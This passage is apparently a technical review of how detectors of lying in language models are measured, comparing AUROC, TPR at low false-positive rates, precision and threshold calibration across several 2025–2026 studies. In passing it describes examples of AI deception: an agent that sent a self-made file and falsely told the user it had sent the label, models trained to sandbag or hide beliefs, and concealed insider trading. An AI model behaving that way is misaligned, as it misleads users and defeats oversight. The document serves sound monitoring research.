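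The h's are the averaged activations and the w's are fixed weights. To find the weights, researchers record activations from deceptive and honest examples, often the same statements run once with an instruction to deceive and once with an instruction to be honest. They then fit a logistic regression or subtract the average activations of the honest examples from those of the deceptive ones.

A probe takes almost no compute to run and might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the text, but it may instead detect something that merely accompanied lying in the training examples, such as negation or a style of writing. EleutherAI ran five linear probes on a wide range of datasets, and each ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset.

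A judge is a second language model that reads the transcript. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge. The judge saw the model's answer and its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before answering. It rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model had lied, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a flag. EleutherAI used a much smaller judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, and split the task into steps. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the model's reply, then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims. Finally, it chose between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the order of the options swapped the second time.

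A judge can sometimes detect a lie that the transcript does not reveal. EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which Gemma 3 27B always gave the same reply, that it did not know the answer. In half of them this was a lie, because Gemma did know. Three judges still reached AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question predicted the lies even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. The judges were probably using their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew.

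The third approach is to ask the model follow-up questions. One version asks 50 yes/no questions unrelated to the original answer and records how much more likely the model is to say "yes" than "no" to each. A logistic regression turns the 50 numbers into a score. Cooney and colleagues introduced another version, the Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe, which asks the model whether it lied in its last message and then reads the activations at the word "yes" or "no". Its training examples include both lies that the model then confesses and lies that it then denies, so the probe cannot rely on the word itself.

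Cooney and colleagues set the threshold for the probes and the unrelated questions so that it flagged 1% of answers to Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions that give a model little reason to lie.

### What a high AUROC guarantees

Suppose that two detectors, D and E, each score 1,000 honest answers and 100 lies. D gives its 20 highest scores to honest answers, the next 100 to the lies, and the lowest 980 to the remaining honest answers. E gives its 98 highest scores to lies, the next 1,000 to the honest answers, and the lowest two to the remaining lies. Both detectors score the lie higher in 98% of the possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so both have an AUROC of 0.98. If the user allows a false positive rate of 1%, which is ten false alarms, D catches none of the lies and E catches 98.

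More generally, let T be the TPR at some false-positive rate f. The ROC curve never falls, so it is no higher than T to the left of f, and no higher than 1 to the right. The area under it is therefore at most fT + (1 − f), which means that

T ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / f

With an AUROC of 0.98, a detector must catch at least 80% of lies at an FPR of 10% and at least 60% at 5%. At 2% or below, it could catch none. At an FPR of 1%, only an AUROC above 0.99 guarantees that a detector catches any lies.

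AUROC says more about balanced accuracy. If b is the best balanced accuracy that any threshold achieves, the TPR never exceeds the FPR by more than 2b − 1. The ROC curve then lies on or below a line parallel to the diagonal and 2b − 1 above it, so the area is at most 1 − 2(1 − b)². Rearranging gives

b ≥ 1 − √((1 − AUROC) / 2)

An AUROC of 0.98 therefore guarantees a balanced accuracy of at least 0.90 at some threshold. If a detector has a high AUROC but a balanced accuracy below this bound, a better threshold would help. If it has a high AUROC but a low TPR at an FPR of 1%, there may be no threshold that fixes the problem, as with detector D.

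### AgentDecept: AUROC 0.979, but few catches at a strict threshold

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The benchmark has 477 variants of everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or splitting a bill. Each variant includes a source of pressure, such as a conflicting order from an authority or a corrupted file. In one run, an agent had to forward a return label it could not read. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified such cases by comparing each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, with three votes per run.

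The team then fed the transcripts to an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations, so the probes test whether one model's activations reveal deception in another model's transcript. A run's score is the highest score of any token the agent wrote. One probe targets falsification, meaning an explicit false claim that the record contradicts. A combined detector also targets concealment and evasive wording. The test used 332 runs by Gemini models.

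| Target | Deceptive / other runs | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three kinds | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

If we join the falsification probe's three points with straight lines, starting from zero and keeping the TPR at 100% above an FPR of 5%, the area under the curve is 0.978, almost exactly the reported AUROC. The curve rises slowly at first and then very steeply. The slow start lowers the AUROC only a little because AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, and FPRs up to 5% make up only a twentieth of that range.

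A TPR of 19% at an FPR of 1% is unusually low for an AUROC of 0.979. If the scores of deceptive and honest runs followed two bell curves of equal width, the TPR would be about 71%. The low TPR suggests that a few honest runs score higher than most deceptive ones, as with detector D. Scoring each run by its highest-scoring token may contribute, since one misleading token is enough to give an honest run a high score.

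The two rates in the table also use different units. Zhang and colleagues measure the TPR per run but set the FPR per neutral turn. A run averages about 16 turns across the benchmark, so an FPR of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs if false alarms were independent. But if the AUROC compares whole runs, as the counts in the table suggest, then by the first formula above, no more than 2.6% of honest runs can score above the strictest threshold. In that case, the false alarms must be concentrated in a few runs.

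At the strictest threshold, the probe caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 10% to 34%. Even 34% is far below what most people would expect from an AUROC of 0.979. But a team that can tolerate the false alarms at the 5% setting would have caught every falsified report in this test.

### Aletheia's Quest: a contest that changed its metric

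*Aletheia's Quest* (2026), from Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), was a month-long lie-detection contest with $50,000 in prizes. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for lies told by models from three families. The models had 27 to 120 billion parameters, and some were fine-tuned to lie in particular styles. Detectors in the black-box track could read the conversation and question the model, and those in the white-box track could also use the model's activations.

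Each detector had to output a score and a yes-or-no decision for every transcript. For the first three weeks, the organizers ranked the leaderboard by balanced accuracy, which depends on the decisions. They then switched to AUROC, which depends only on the scores. This matched the rules published before the contest, under which mean AUROC on held-out datasets would decide the final ranking. After the switch, a team no longer lost points for a badly chosen threshold.

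EleutherAI, which took part, published both metrics for the organizers' baseline detectors. The table shows averages over two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, and three model families.

| Baseline detector | Mean AUROC | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | **0.758** | **0.681** |
| Probe on the answer | 0.644 | 0.538 |
| Probe on a follow-up question | 0.632 | 0.555 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.567 | 0.512 |
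| DYL probe | 0.565 | 0.502 |
| The model's evaluation of its own answer | 0.513 | 0.500 |

The probe on the answer and the probe on a follow-up question rank in opposite orders in the two columns, but the gaps are only 0.012 and 0.017. If each combination of model family and dataset had 400 responses, half of them lies, sampling error alone would be about 0.01 on each average. The follow-up probe's lead on balanced accuracy comes entirely from Qwen on Iris, where it scores 0.818 and the probe on the answer scores 0.635. On the other five combinations, the probe on the answer has the higher average, 0.518 to 0.503. These results give no good reason to prefer either probe.

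A larger reversal appears for Gemma on Notus. The DYL probe has a higher AUROC than the judge (0.705 to 0.530) but a lower balanced accuracy (0.500 to 0.552). An AUROC of 0.705 guarantees a balanced accuracy of at least 0.61 at some threshold, so the probe's 0.500 is due to a poor choice of threshold. AUROC correctly ranks the probe as the more informative detector here, although the judge made better decisions at the thresholds used.

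The metric also affects how difficult the contest looks. On Iris, the baseline judge averaged 0.961 on AUROC but 0.821 on balanced accuracy. EleutherAI argues that, measured by AUROC, the dataset was close to solved before anyone had entered. Measured by balanced accuracy, there still seemed to be plenty to improve, but some of that room came only from the choice of threshold, because with an AUROC of 0.961, some threshold must reach a balanced accuracy of at least 0.86. On Notus, the judge was close to chance on both metrics, so its main problem there was a lack of signal.

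There is no sign that the switch decided who led the contest. EleutherAI led before and after it, with a final AUROC of 0.945 in the white-box track, until a team called SAIN reached about 0.97 on the last day. Both were validation scores. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 30 published entries had a mean AUROC of 0.868 on eight of the ten held-out datasets. On transcripts of Blood on the Clocktower, a game of bluffing, no white-box entry scored above 0.610.

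### A probe that ranks lies well and flags none

Al Zami and colleagues also tested several detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models wrote. Their main experiments used five of the benchmark's datasets for Llama 3.3 70B. One detector was an ordinary supervised probe, trained on statements that the model made when instructed to be honest or to deceive.

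The other detectors needed no examples labeled as lies. For the "role-play direction", the team had Llama play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They then subtracted the average activations for the honest characters from the average for the deceptive ones. The characters came from a published set, plus ten that the team added. For the "knowledge direction", they wrote the same denial of knowing the answer into the model's replies to two sets of questions. The denial was false for the first set, because the model knew the answers, and true for the second, because nobody could know them. The difference in average activations between the two sets gives the detector's weights. A combined detector adds the role-play and knowledge scores.

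The table gives each detector's mean AUROC over the five datasets and the average share of lies it catches when the threshold flags 1%, 5% or 10% of each dataset's honest answers.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | **0.906** | 38% | 63% | 73% |
| Role-play direction | 0.899 | **47%** | **68%** | **77%** |
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 21% | 42% | 56% |
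| Role-play, published characters only | 0.798 | 34% | 49% | 58% |
| Supervised probe | 0.778 | 32% | 53% | 66% |

The AUROCs of the combined detector and the role-play direction do not differ clearly (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.004 to 0.018). But at an FPR of 1%, the role-play direction catches 47% of lies and the combined detector only 38%. At the Alpaca threshold, the combined detector catches more lies (47%, compared with 41%), but it also flags 7% of honest answers, compared with 3% for the role-play direction. A reader who saw only the share of lies caught at the Alpaca threshold would choose the combined detector, even though it catches fewer lies when both detectors have an FPR of 1%.

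The ranking of the knowledge direction and the supervised probe reverses more clearly. The knowledge direction has a higher mean AUROC, 0.825 to 0.778, but catches fewer lies at all three false-positive rates. Much of this reversal comes from one dataset about insider trading, where the supervised probe usually ranks honest answers above lies and has an AUROC of 0.338. Without that dataset, the probe's mean AUROC would be 0.89, well above the knowledge direction's 0.81. A reversed ranking greatly lowers a mean AUROC, but it can have little effect on TPR at an FPR of 1%, because even random guessing catches only 1% of lies at that rate.

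The most extreme result comes from a dataset in which Llama denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it has shown it can answer. The dataset has 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers. The supervised probe has an AUROC of 0.936, but at the Alpaca threshold it flags none of the lies and has a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Its AUROC guarantees that some other threshold would give a balanced accuracy of at least 0.82, so a large part of the failure comes from the threshold.

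One variant of the role-play direction is built from characters who falsely deny knowing things and characters who are honest about what they know. On the same dataset, it has an AUROC of 0.919 and a balanced accuracy of 0.91. Its balanced accuracy is far higher than the supervised probe's, though its AUROC is slightly lower. But it gets these scores by flagging denials of knowledge. It flags 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest statements that the model does not know the answer. Only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are denials, so flagging nearly all of them gives an FPR of only about 6%. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916.

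Al Zami and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on replies that all consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On these 78 lies and 112 honest denials, the supervised probe has an AUROC of 0.779 and the variant 0.712. About one in 40 randomly chosen directions reaches 0.733 or more, so the variant's score is within the range that random directions reach by chance. The high balanced accuracy on the full dataset came from the wording of the examples, a problem that no choice of metric would have corrected.

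### Lies that come from training

Most of these tests use models that lie because of an instruction or a difficult situation. Cooney and colleagues also examined model organisms, which are models trained to show an unwanted behavior so that researchers can test detection methods. They trained 13 model organisms of seven types, using two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type assumes that the user is a woman and adapts its answers accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on math questions in English and denies it.

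A trained model might repeat a false statement without believing it is false, and then it would not be lying. Cooney and colleagues therefore kept only answers where the chain of thought showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into French when the French grammar depends on the speaker's gender.

The table compares the median results on these organisms with those on the same base models when prompted to lie. The Apollo probe is a linear probe that uses a design the evaluation group Apollo Research published in 2025.

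| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | **0.75** | **0.85** | 0.52 |
| DYL probe | 0.87 | **0.75** | 0.81 | **0.65** |
| Unrelated questions | **0.93** | 0.62 | **0.85** | 0.50 |

On the trained organisms, the Apollo and DYL probes tie on AUROC, but the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is near chance and the DYL probe's is not. An AUROC of 0.75 guarantees a balanced accuracy of at least 0.65 at some threshold. The DYL probe achieves 0.65 in practice, and the Apollo probe could have too with a better threshold. The Apollo probe's scores therefore contain information about trained lies, which its balanced accuracy alone doesn't show.

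These balanced accuracies mean that the TPR exceeded the FPR by 30 percentage points for the DYL probe, 4 for the Apollo probe and zero for the unrelated questions. If the FPR on honest answers had stayed at the intended 1%, the three detectors would have caught about 31%, 5% and 1% of the lies. It would be hard to predict such large differences from the AUROCs, which were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.62.

The judge did best, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, which is a gap of 64 points. But Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the chain of thought, which the judge could read. They acknowledge that this favors the judge, and we can infer little from its result about a model that also keeps its intentions out of its reasoning.

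They also prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The DYL probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90 on this model, so its weaker results on the trained versions probably come from the training itself. The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68 even on this model, which suggests that it does not transfer well to this kind of lie.

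*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.94 for a newer probe on the same seven types of organism, compared with 0.75 for the DYL probe. The new probe was better on two of the three groups of organisms and slightly worse on the math group. The comparison is not exact, because the newer study used organisms from only one of the two Qwen models, and the new probe was trained on 163,016 transcripts that were far more varied than the DYL probe's questions about cities. An AUROC of 0.94 guarantees a balanced accuracy of at least 0.82 at some threshold, so the signal is much stronger than the earlier results suggested, but the probe could still catch no lies at an FPR of 1%.

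### AUROC or TPR at a low FPR?

The case for AUROC is that it measures how well a detector separates lies from true statements without depending on a particular threshold. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) use it as their main metric in *Beyond Liars' Bench* because they want to compare how well different internal representations make this distinction. They accept that detectors in real use need strict limits on false positives, but leave that question for later work. In research on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. AUROC suits this comparison because a threshold that works for one kind of lie may be wrong for another, even if the detector still separates lies from true statements.

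AUROC also makes better use of a small test set. One of the five Llama datasets has only 100 honest answers, so a single answer determines the threshold at an FPR of 1%. AUROC uses all 16,700 pairs of a lie and an honest answer in that dataset.

The case for TPR at a low FPR is that it measures what a monitor would achieve. A company that checks every answer from a widely used model can't investigate 10% of the honest ones, particularly if lies are rare. Zhang and colleagues warn that a detector with a high AUROC may still catch little under a strict limit on false alarms. Al Zami and colleagues recommend reporting detection at a fixed threshold alongside any ranking metric.

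Their results also show that bad thresholds are only part of the problem. When they reset the supervised probe's threshold on each dataset to flag 1% of its honest answers, the share of lies caught rose only from 28% to 32%. None of the six detectors they tested this way on four models caught half of the lies, and on Qwen none caught more than 3%. Moving the threshold does not help much because these detectors score too many honest answers higher than most lies.

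TPR at a low FPR also has a weakness, because the result depends on which FPR researchers choose. The AgentDecept probe catches 19% of falsified reports at an FPR of 1% and all of them at 5%. On Liars' Bench, at an FPR of 1%, the role-play direction with only the published characters catches 34% of lies, slightly more than the supervised probe's 32%. At 10%, it catches 58% and the supervised probe catches 66%. Researchers who choose the FPR after seeing such results could make either detector look better.

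*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026), which describes a contest to detect whether a model's training data included a given file, says it uses AUROC because researchers in that field have not agreed on an acceptable FPR. But a team that is unsure whether to allow an FPR of 1% or 5% can usually rule out 50%, and AUROC gives 95% of its weight to FPRs above 5%. A partial AUROC, which averages the TPR over a limited range of FPRs, fits this situation better. Between FPRs of 0 and 5%, the average TPR is 60% for detector D and 98% for detector E, although both have an AUROC of 0.98. For AgentDecept's falsification probe, it is about 57% if we again join the points with straight lines.

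Which metric is better depends on what a team wants from the detector. Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be one useful tool among several in an investigation, and the strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. A moderate AUROC may be enough for the weak hope, since an investigator can use the scores to decide which answers to examine first.

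The strong hope requires a high TPR, because a detector that misses most lies provides little evidence of honesty when it passes an answer. When a detector passes an answer, the odds that the answer is a lie change by a factor of (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR). Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being a lie. If a detector with a TPR of 19% and an FPR of 1% passes it, the chance falls only to 45%. If detector E passes it, the chance falls to 2%.

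## Does a detector's threshold still hold when deception is rare or the traffic changes?

A TPR at a fixed FPR comes from one threshold, one set of deceptive responses and one set of honest ones. It holds in use only if the threshold is right and the honest responses resemble real traffic, so it isn't a complete answer to the weaknesses of AUROC. Even if it holds, a team can't use it alone to work out what share of its flags will be correct, because that also depends on how rare deception is.

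### Apollo's probes and a misplaced threshold

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research tried two training datasets, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive and the other containing responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic behavior by Llama 3.3 70B, such as hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. These are some of the strongest published results in lie detection, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged them too weak for a robust defense.

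Cooney and colleagues re-implemented the method in 2026 and could match the published figures only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores every token and averages the scores over a response, so the threshold should be the average score that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the responses and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceed. With the threshold corrected, the true positive rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

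Since the TPR fell, the corrected threshold must be higher, and the old one was presumably flagging more than 1% of ordinary responses. Differences in response length could have caused this. Suppose 97 chat responses have 300 tokens each and low scores, and three have ten tokens each and high scores. The short responses supply only 30 of the 29,130 tokens, so they barely affect a threshold based on pooled tokens. If all three score above it, the FPR is 3%.

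AUROC uses no threshold, so the correction would not have changed it. For the same reason, AUROC cannot reveal such mistakes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that thresholds were unstable and that small choices, such as which layer the probe reads, could change the TPR a lot.

The 1% also refers to chat unrelated to deception. Honest responses in situations that encourage lying may score higher, as they did with Al Zami and colleagues' combined detector.

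### What happens when deception is rare

Suppose a company checks 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive, with a detector that has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. The detector flags 95 of the deceptive transcripts and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only 95 of the 1,094 flags (8.7%) are correct. At the corrected TPR of 73.2%, only 6.8% of flags would be correct.

This share is the precision, which depends on the base rate π:

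precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

The same relation is easier to use as odds:

odds that a flag is right = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

A flag from this detector is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of deception by 95, but those odds start at 1 to 999, so most flags are still wrong. For half of the flags to be right, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.095% with no loss of TPR.

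To see how the base rate affects other metrics, suppose a detector assigns a probability of 0.99 to every transcript it flags and 0.05 to every other. These probabilities are almost perfectly calibrated if half the transcripts are deceptive, as in many test sets. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the average precision over all levels of recall. For comparison, the table includes a dummy detector that assigns the base rate to every transcript.

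| Metric | 50% deceptive | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| FPR | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 99.0% | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| AUPRC | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Brier score | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Brier score of the dummy | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
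| Log loss | 0.128 | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Log loss of the dummy | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.056 | 0.008 |

The top four rows stay constant as long as deceptive and honest transcripts keep the same score distributions and only their proportions change.

An unchanged detector's accuracy, Brier score and log loss all improve as deception becomes rarer, but the dummy's improve faster. When half the transcripts are deceptive, the detector's Brier score is far better than the dummy's. At a base rate of 0.1% it is about 12 times as bad, because the detector still assigns a probability of 0.99 to the transcripts it flags, though fewer than 9% of them are now deceptive.

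A team that knows the new base rate can correct each probability by converting it to odds, multiplying by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old base-rate odds. This turns 0.99 into about 0.09. The Brier score falls to 0.00092, about 8% lower than the dummy's 0.0010. The detector ranks cases as well as before, but at this base rate its ranking barely affects the Brier score.

*Machine learning for Alzheimer's disease progression under extreme class imbalance* shows the same pattern in medicine. Only 0.5% of patients progressed within 24 months, and the model had an AUROC of 0.912 but an AUPRC of about 0.05. Its Brier score was low, mostly because progression was rare.

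A second check can raise precision. If a more careful reviewer confirmed 90% of the 95 true flags and wrongly confirmed 1% of the 999 false ones, about 86 true flags and 10 false ones would remain, giving a precision of about 90%. This estimate is optimistic because whatever misled the first detector may also mislead the reviewer.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a related arrangement that Google DeepMind uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

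### Precision-recall or ROC?

Many researchers prefer precision-recall curves for rare events because precision depends on the base rate. In the much-cited *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue that ROC plots can mislead on imbalanced data because readers misinterpret a low FPR. Even when the FPR is low, false alarms may far outnumber true ones. *ESR Essentials*, practice guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, also calls AUPRC far more informative than AUROC when a disease is rare.

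McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. They set the threshold at the score of each positive case in turn and average over those thresholds:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged)

AUPRC divides the false positive rate by the share of cases the detector flags, which is small at a high threshold. False alarms near the top of the ranking therefore count for more than those further down, while AUROC counts them all equally. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positive cases are.

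Detectors D and E from the previous section both have an AUROC of 0.98. D ranks 20 of the 1,000 honest answers above all 100 lies, and E ranks two of the lies below all the honest answers. D's AUPRC is 0.65 and E's is 0.98. If there were ten times as many honest answers with the same distribution of scores, D's AUPRC would drop to 0.19 and E's would stay at 0.98. *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs* gives formulas for the highest and lowest AUPRC possible at a given AUROC, and warns that a good AUROC does not imply a high AUPRC on imbalanced data.

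E has a clearly higher AUPRC than D, but a user might still prefer D. At its best threshold, D catches every lie and raises 20 false alarms, while E raises none and misses two lies. D is the better choice if a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. With ten times as many honest answers, D raises 200 false alarms, and a miss would have to be more than 100 times as bad. So for a fixed view of how bad each error is, rarity matters because it increases the number of false alarms for every lie caught. But the choice also depends on how bad each error is, which AUPRC does not take into account.

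McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when misses are especially harmful or nobody knows how the detector will be used. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are a serious problem and only the top of the ranking matters, as when a drug company picks a few molecules for expensive trials. A language-model search of more than 1.5 million papers, together with a manual search, found 424 that claimed AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

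They also show that AUPRC can favor groups in which positive cases are more common. They simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. Repeatedly choosing the changes that most improved overall AUPRC helped mainly the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation, this method lowered the 1% group's AUROC. On real data the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. If a developer's coding agents deceive more often than its chatbots, tuning a detector by AUPRC might improve it mostly on the agents.

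Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from simulations in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. One point on an ROC curve gave a precision of 0.87 with one positive case for every nine negatives, and 0.39 with one for every 99. They argue that the curve doesn't hide this difference, since anyone who knows the base rate can calculate the precision from the TPR and FPR. They also tried to remove the effect of the base rate from AUPRC by subtracting the base rate, dividing by it or rescaling, but none of these worked because the effect depends on the classifier. This is a serious problem for comparing published lie detectors by AUPRC, because their test sets contain very different shares of lies.

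For users who care about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC over low false positive rates. It distinguished two simulated classifiers that the full AUROC could not, and it did not change with the base rate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) also defend AUROC in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, but object to the partial version. They argue that a fixed minimum for sensitivity or specificity has no basis in decision theory, because the acceptable level depends on the base rate and on the other error rate.

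Their objection also applies to TPR at an FPR of 1%. At that setting, the detector in the table produces 10.5 false alarms for every catch when the base rate is 0.1%, but about one false alarm for every 10.6 catches when it is 10%. Whether those false alarms are acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is, as with the cost-based threshold. But a fixed FPR makes sense for a team with limited reading time, because when nearly all the traffic is honest, the FPR determines how many transcripts the team has to read.

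AUROC and AUPRC also differ in how well they distinguish classifiers of similar quality in a limited sample. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, simulated a series of steadily improving classifiers and compared each metric's response to an improvement with its random variation between samples. AUROC usually distinguished the classifiers better. AUPRC did better when all the classifiers were already good and positive cases were rare, which is the situation monitor developers hope to reach.

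*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) points out, for the detection of early esophageal cancer, that neither area under the curve shows how many false alarms to expect. To estimate that number, a team needs the false positive rate at its own threshold, measured on its own traffic.

### A threshold set on the wrong traffic

The base-rate calculation assumed that the FPR stays at 1% in use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for detectors of prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. Like lie detectors, these detectors have to find rare bad cases among ordinary ones.

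The team set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied the same threshold to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users wrote. MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with those of reference prompts. GradSafe uses gradients, HiddenDetect uses the model's hidden states, and the perplexity detector measures how unusual the text is. The table gives each detector's false positive rate (FPR) on ToxicChat for each of the four models tested.

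| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Of the 20 rates, 19 exceed the intended 5%. The team calculated that chance alone could explain rates up to about 9%, but most are higher. Again, 19 of the 20 exceeded 5% on WildChat, a second set of real prompts.

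A threshold set on Dolly prompts raises more false alarms than one set on ToxicChat because Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. Sample size does not explain the difference. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it still raised fewer false alarms than the Dolly threshold. MTK and the linear probe probably score Dolly prompts lower partly because the team used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text when building the two detectors.

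With thresholds set on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK's false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But the detectors caught much less at these thresholds, and their ranking changed on Llama 2.

| Detector on Llama 2 | Caught, Dolly threshold | Caught, ToxicChat threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | **96.5%** | 57.0% | 0.935 |
| Linear probe | 95.4% | **70.5%** | **0.950** |
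| GradSafe | 77.5% | 69.7% | 0.937 |

MTK drops from first place to last. As with Apollo's probes, part of its apparent success came from flagging more harmless text than intended. AUROC ranks the methods in the same order as the better-calibrated thresholds do, although MTK and GradSafe differ by only 0.002 in AUROC. TPR at a nominal FPR can therefore be a worse guide than AUROC if nobody has checked the actual FPR on realistic traffic.

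A change in prompt length can also make a threshold unreliable. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalized poorly to long ones, and that one common design, the attention probe, raised too many false alarms on them. They therefore tested every probe on kinds of data not used to set its threshold, including long prompts from ordinary traffic. New probe designs improved results on long prompts, but good results across the other kinds of data also required more varied training examples.

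### How many honest examples does a low FPR need?

*PSA*, a forum post, recommends that alignment researchers report the true positive rate at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The 0.1% rate is attractive for a monitor because it would mean only 100 false alarms in 100,000 honest transcripts, but showing that a detector meets it requires a large test set.

With 200 calibration prompts, a team can aim for an FPR of 1% by setting the threshold at the third-highest score, so that exactly two prompts lie above it. Even if the prompts are a random sample of the real traffic, the true FPR has a 95% chance of being between 0.3% and 3.6%. At a TPR of 95% and a base rate of 0.1%, the precision could then be anywhere from 3% to 24%.

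Small errors in a threshold can affect the TPR even more. For one group of 500 prompts that MTK should have flagged on Llama 2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that the TPR rose from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. On their evaluation set of 500 harmless prompts, that increase in the FPR amounts to 11 more false alarms.

A team can check its threshold on new honest responses. If the true FPR is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent responses is

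(1 − f)ⁿ

A detector with a false positive rate (FPR) of about 1% has a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 300 honest responses. Zero false alarms in 300 responses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the FPR is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the FPR is below 0.1%, a team needs 2,995 honest responses with no false alarms.

In practice, a team needs many more than 2,995 responses to show that a detector's false positive rate (FPR) is below 0.1%, because a test of that size allows no false alarms and a good detector would often fail it. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05% would raise at least one false alarm in 2,995 responses about 78% of the time. With 20,000 responses, the team can allow up to 12 false alarms and still claim an FPR below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the same detector would pass about 79% of the time.

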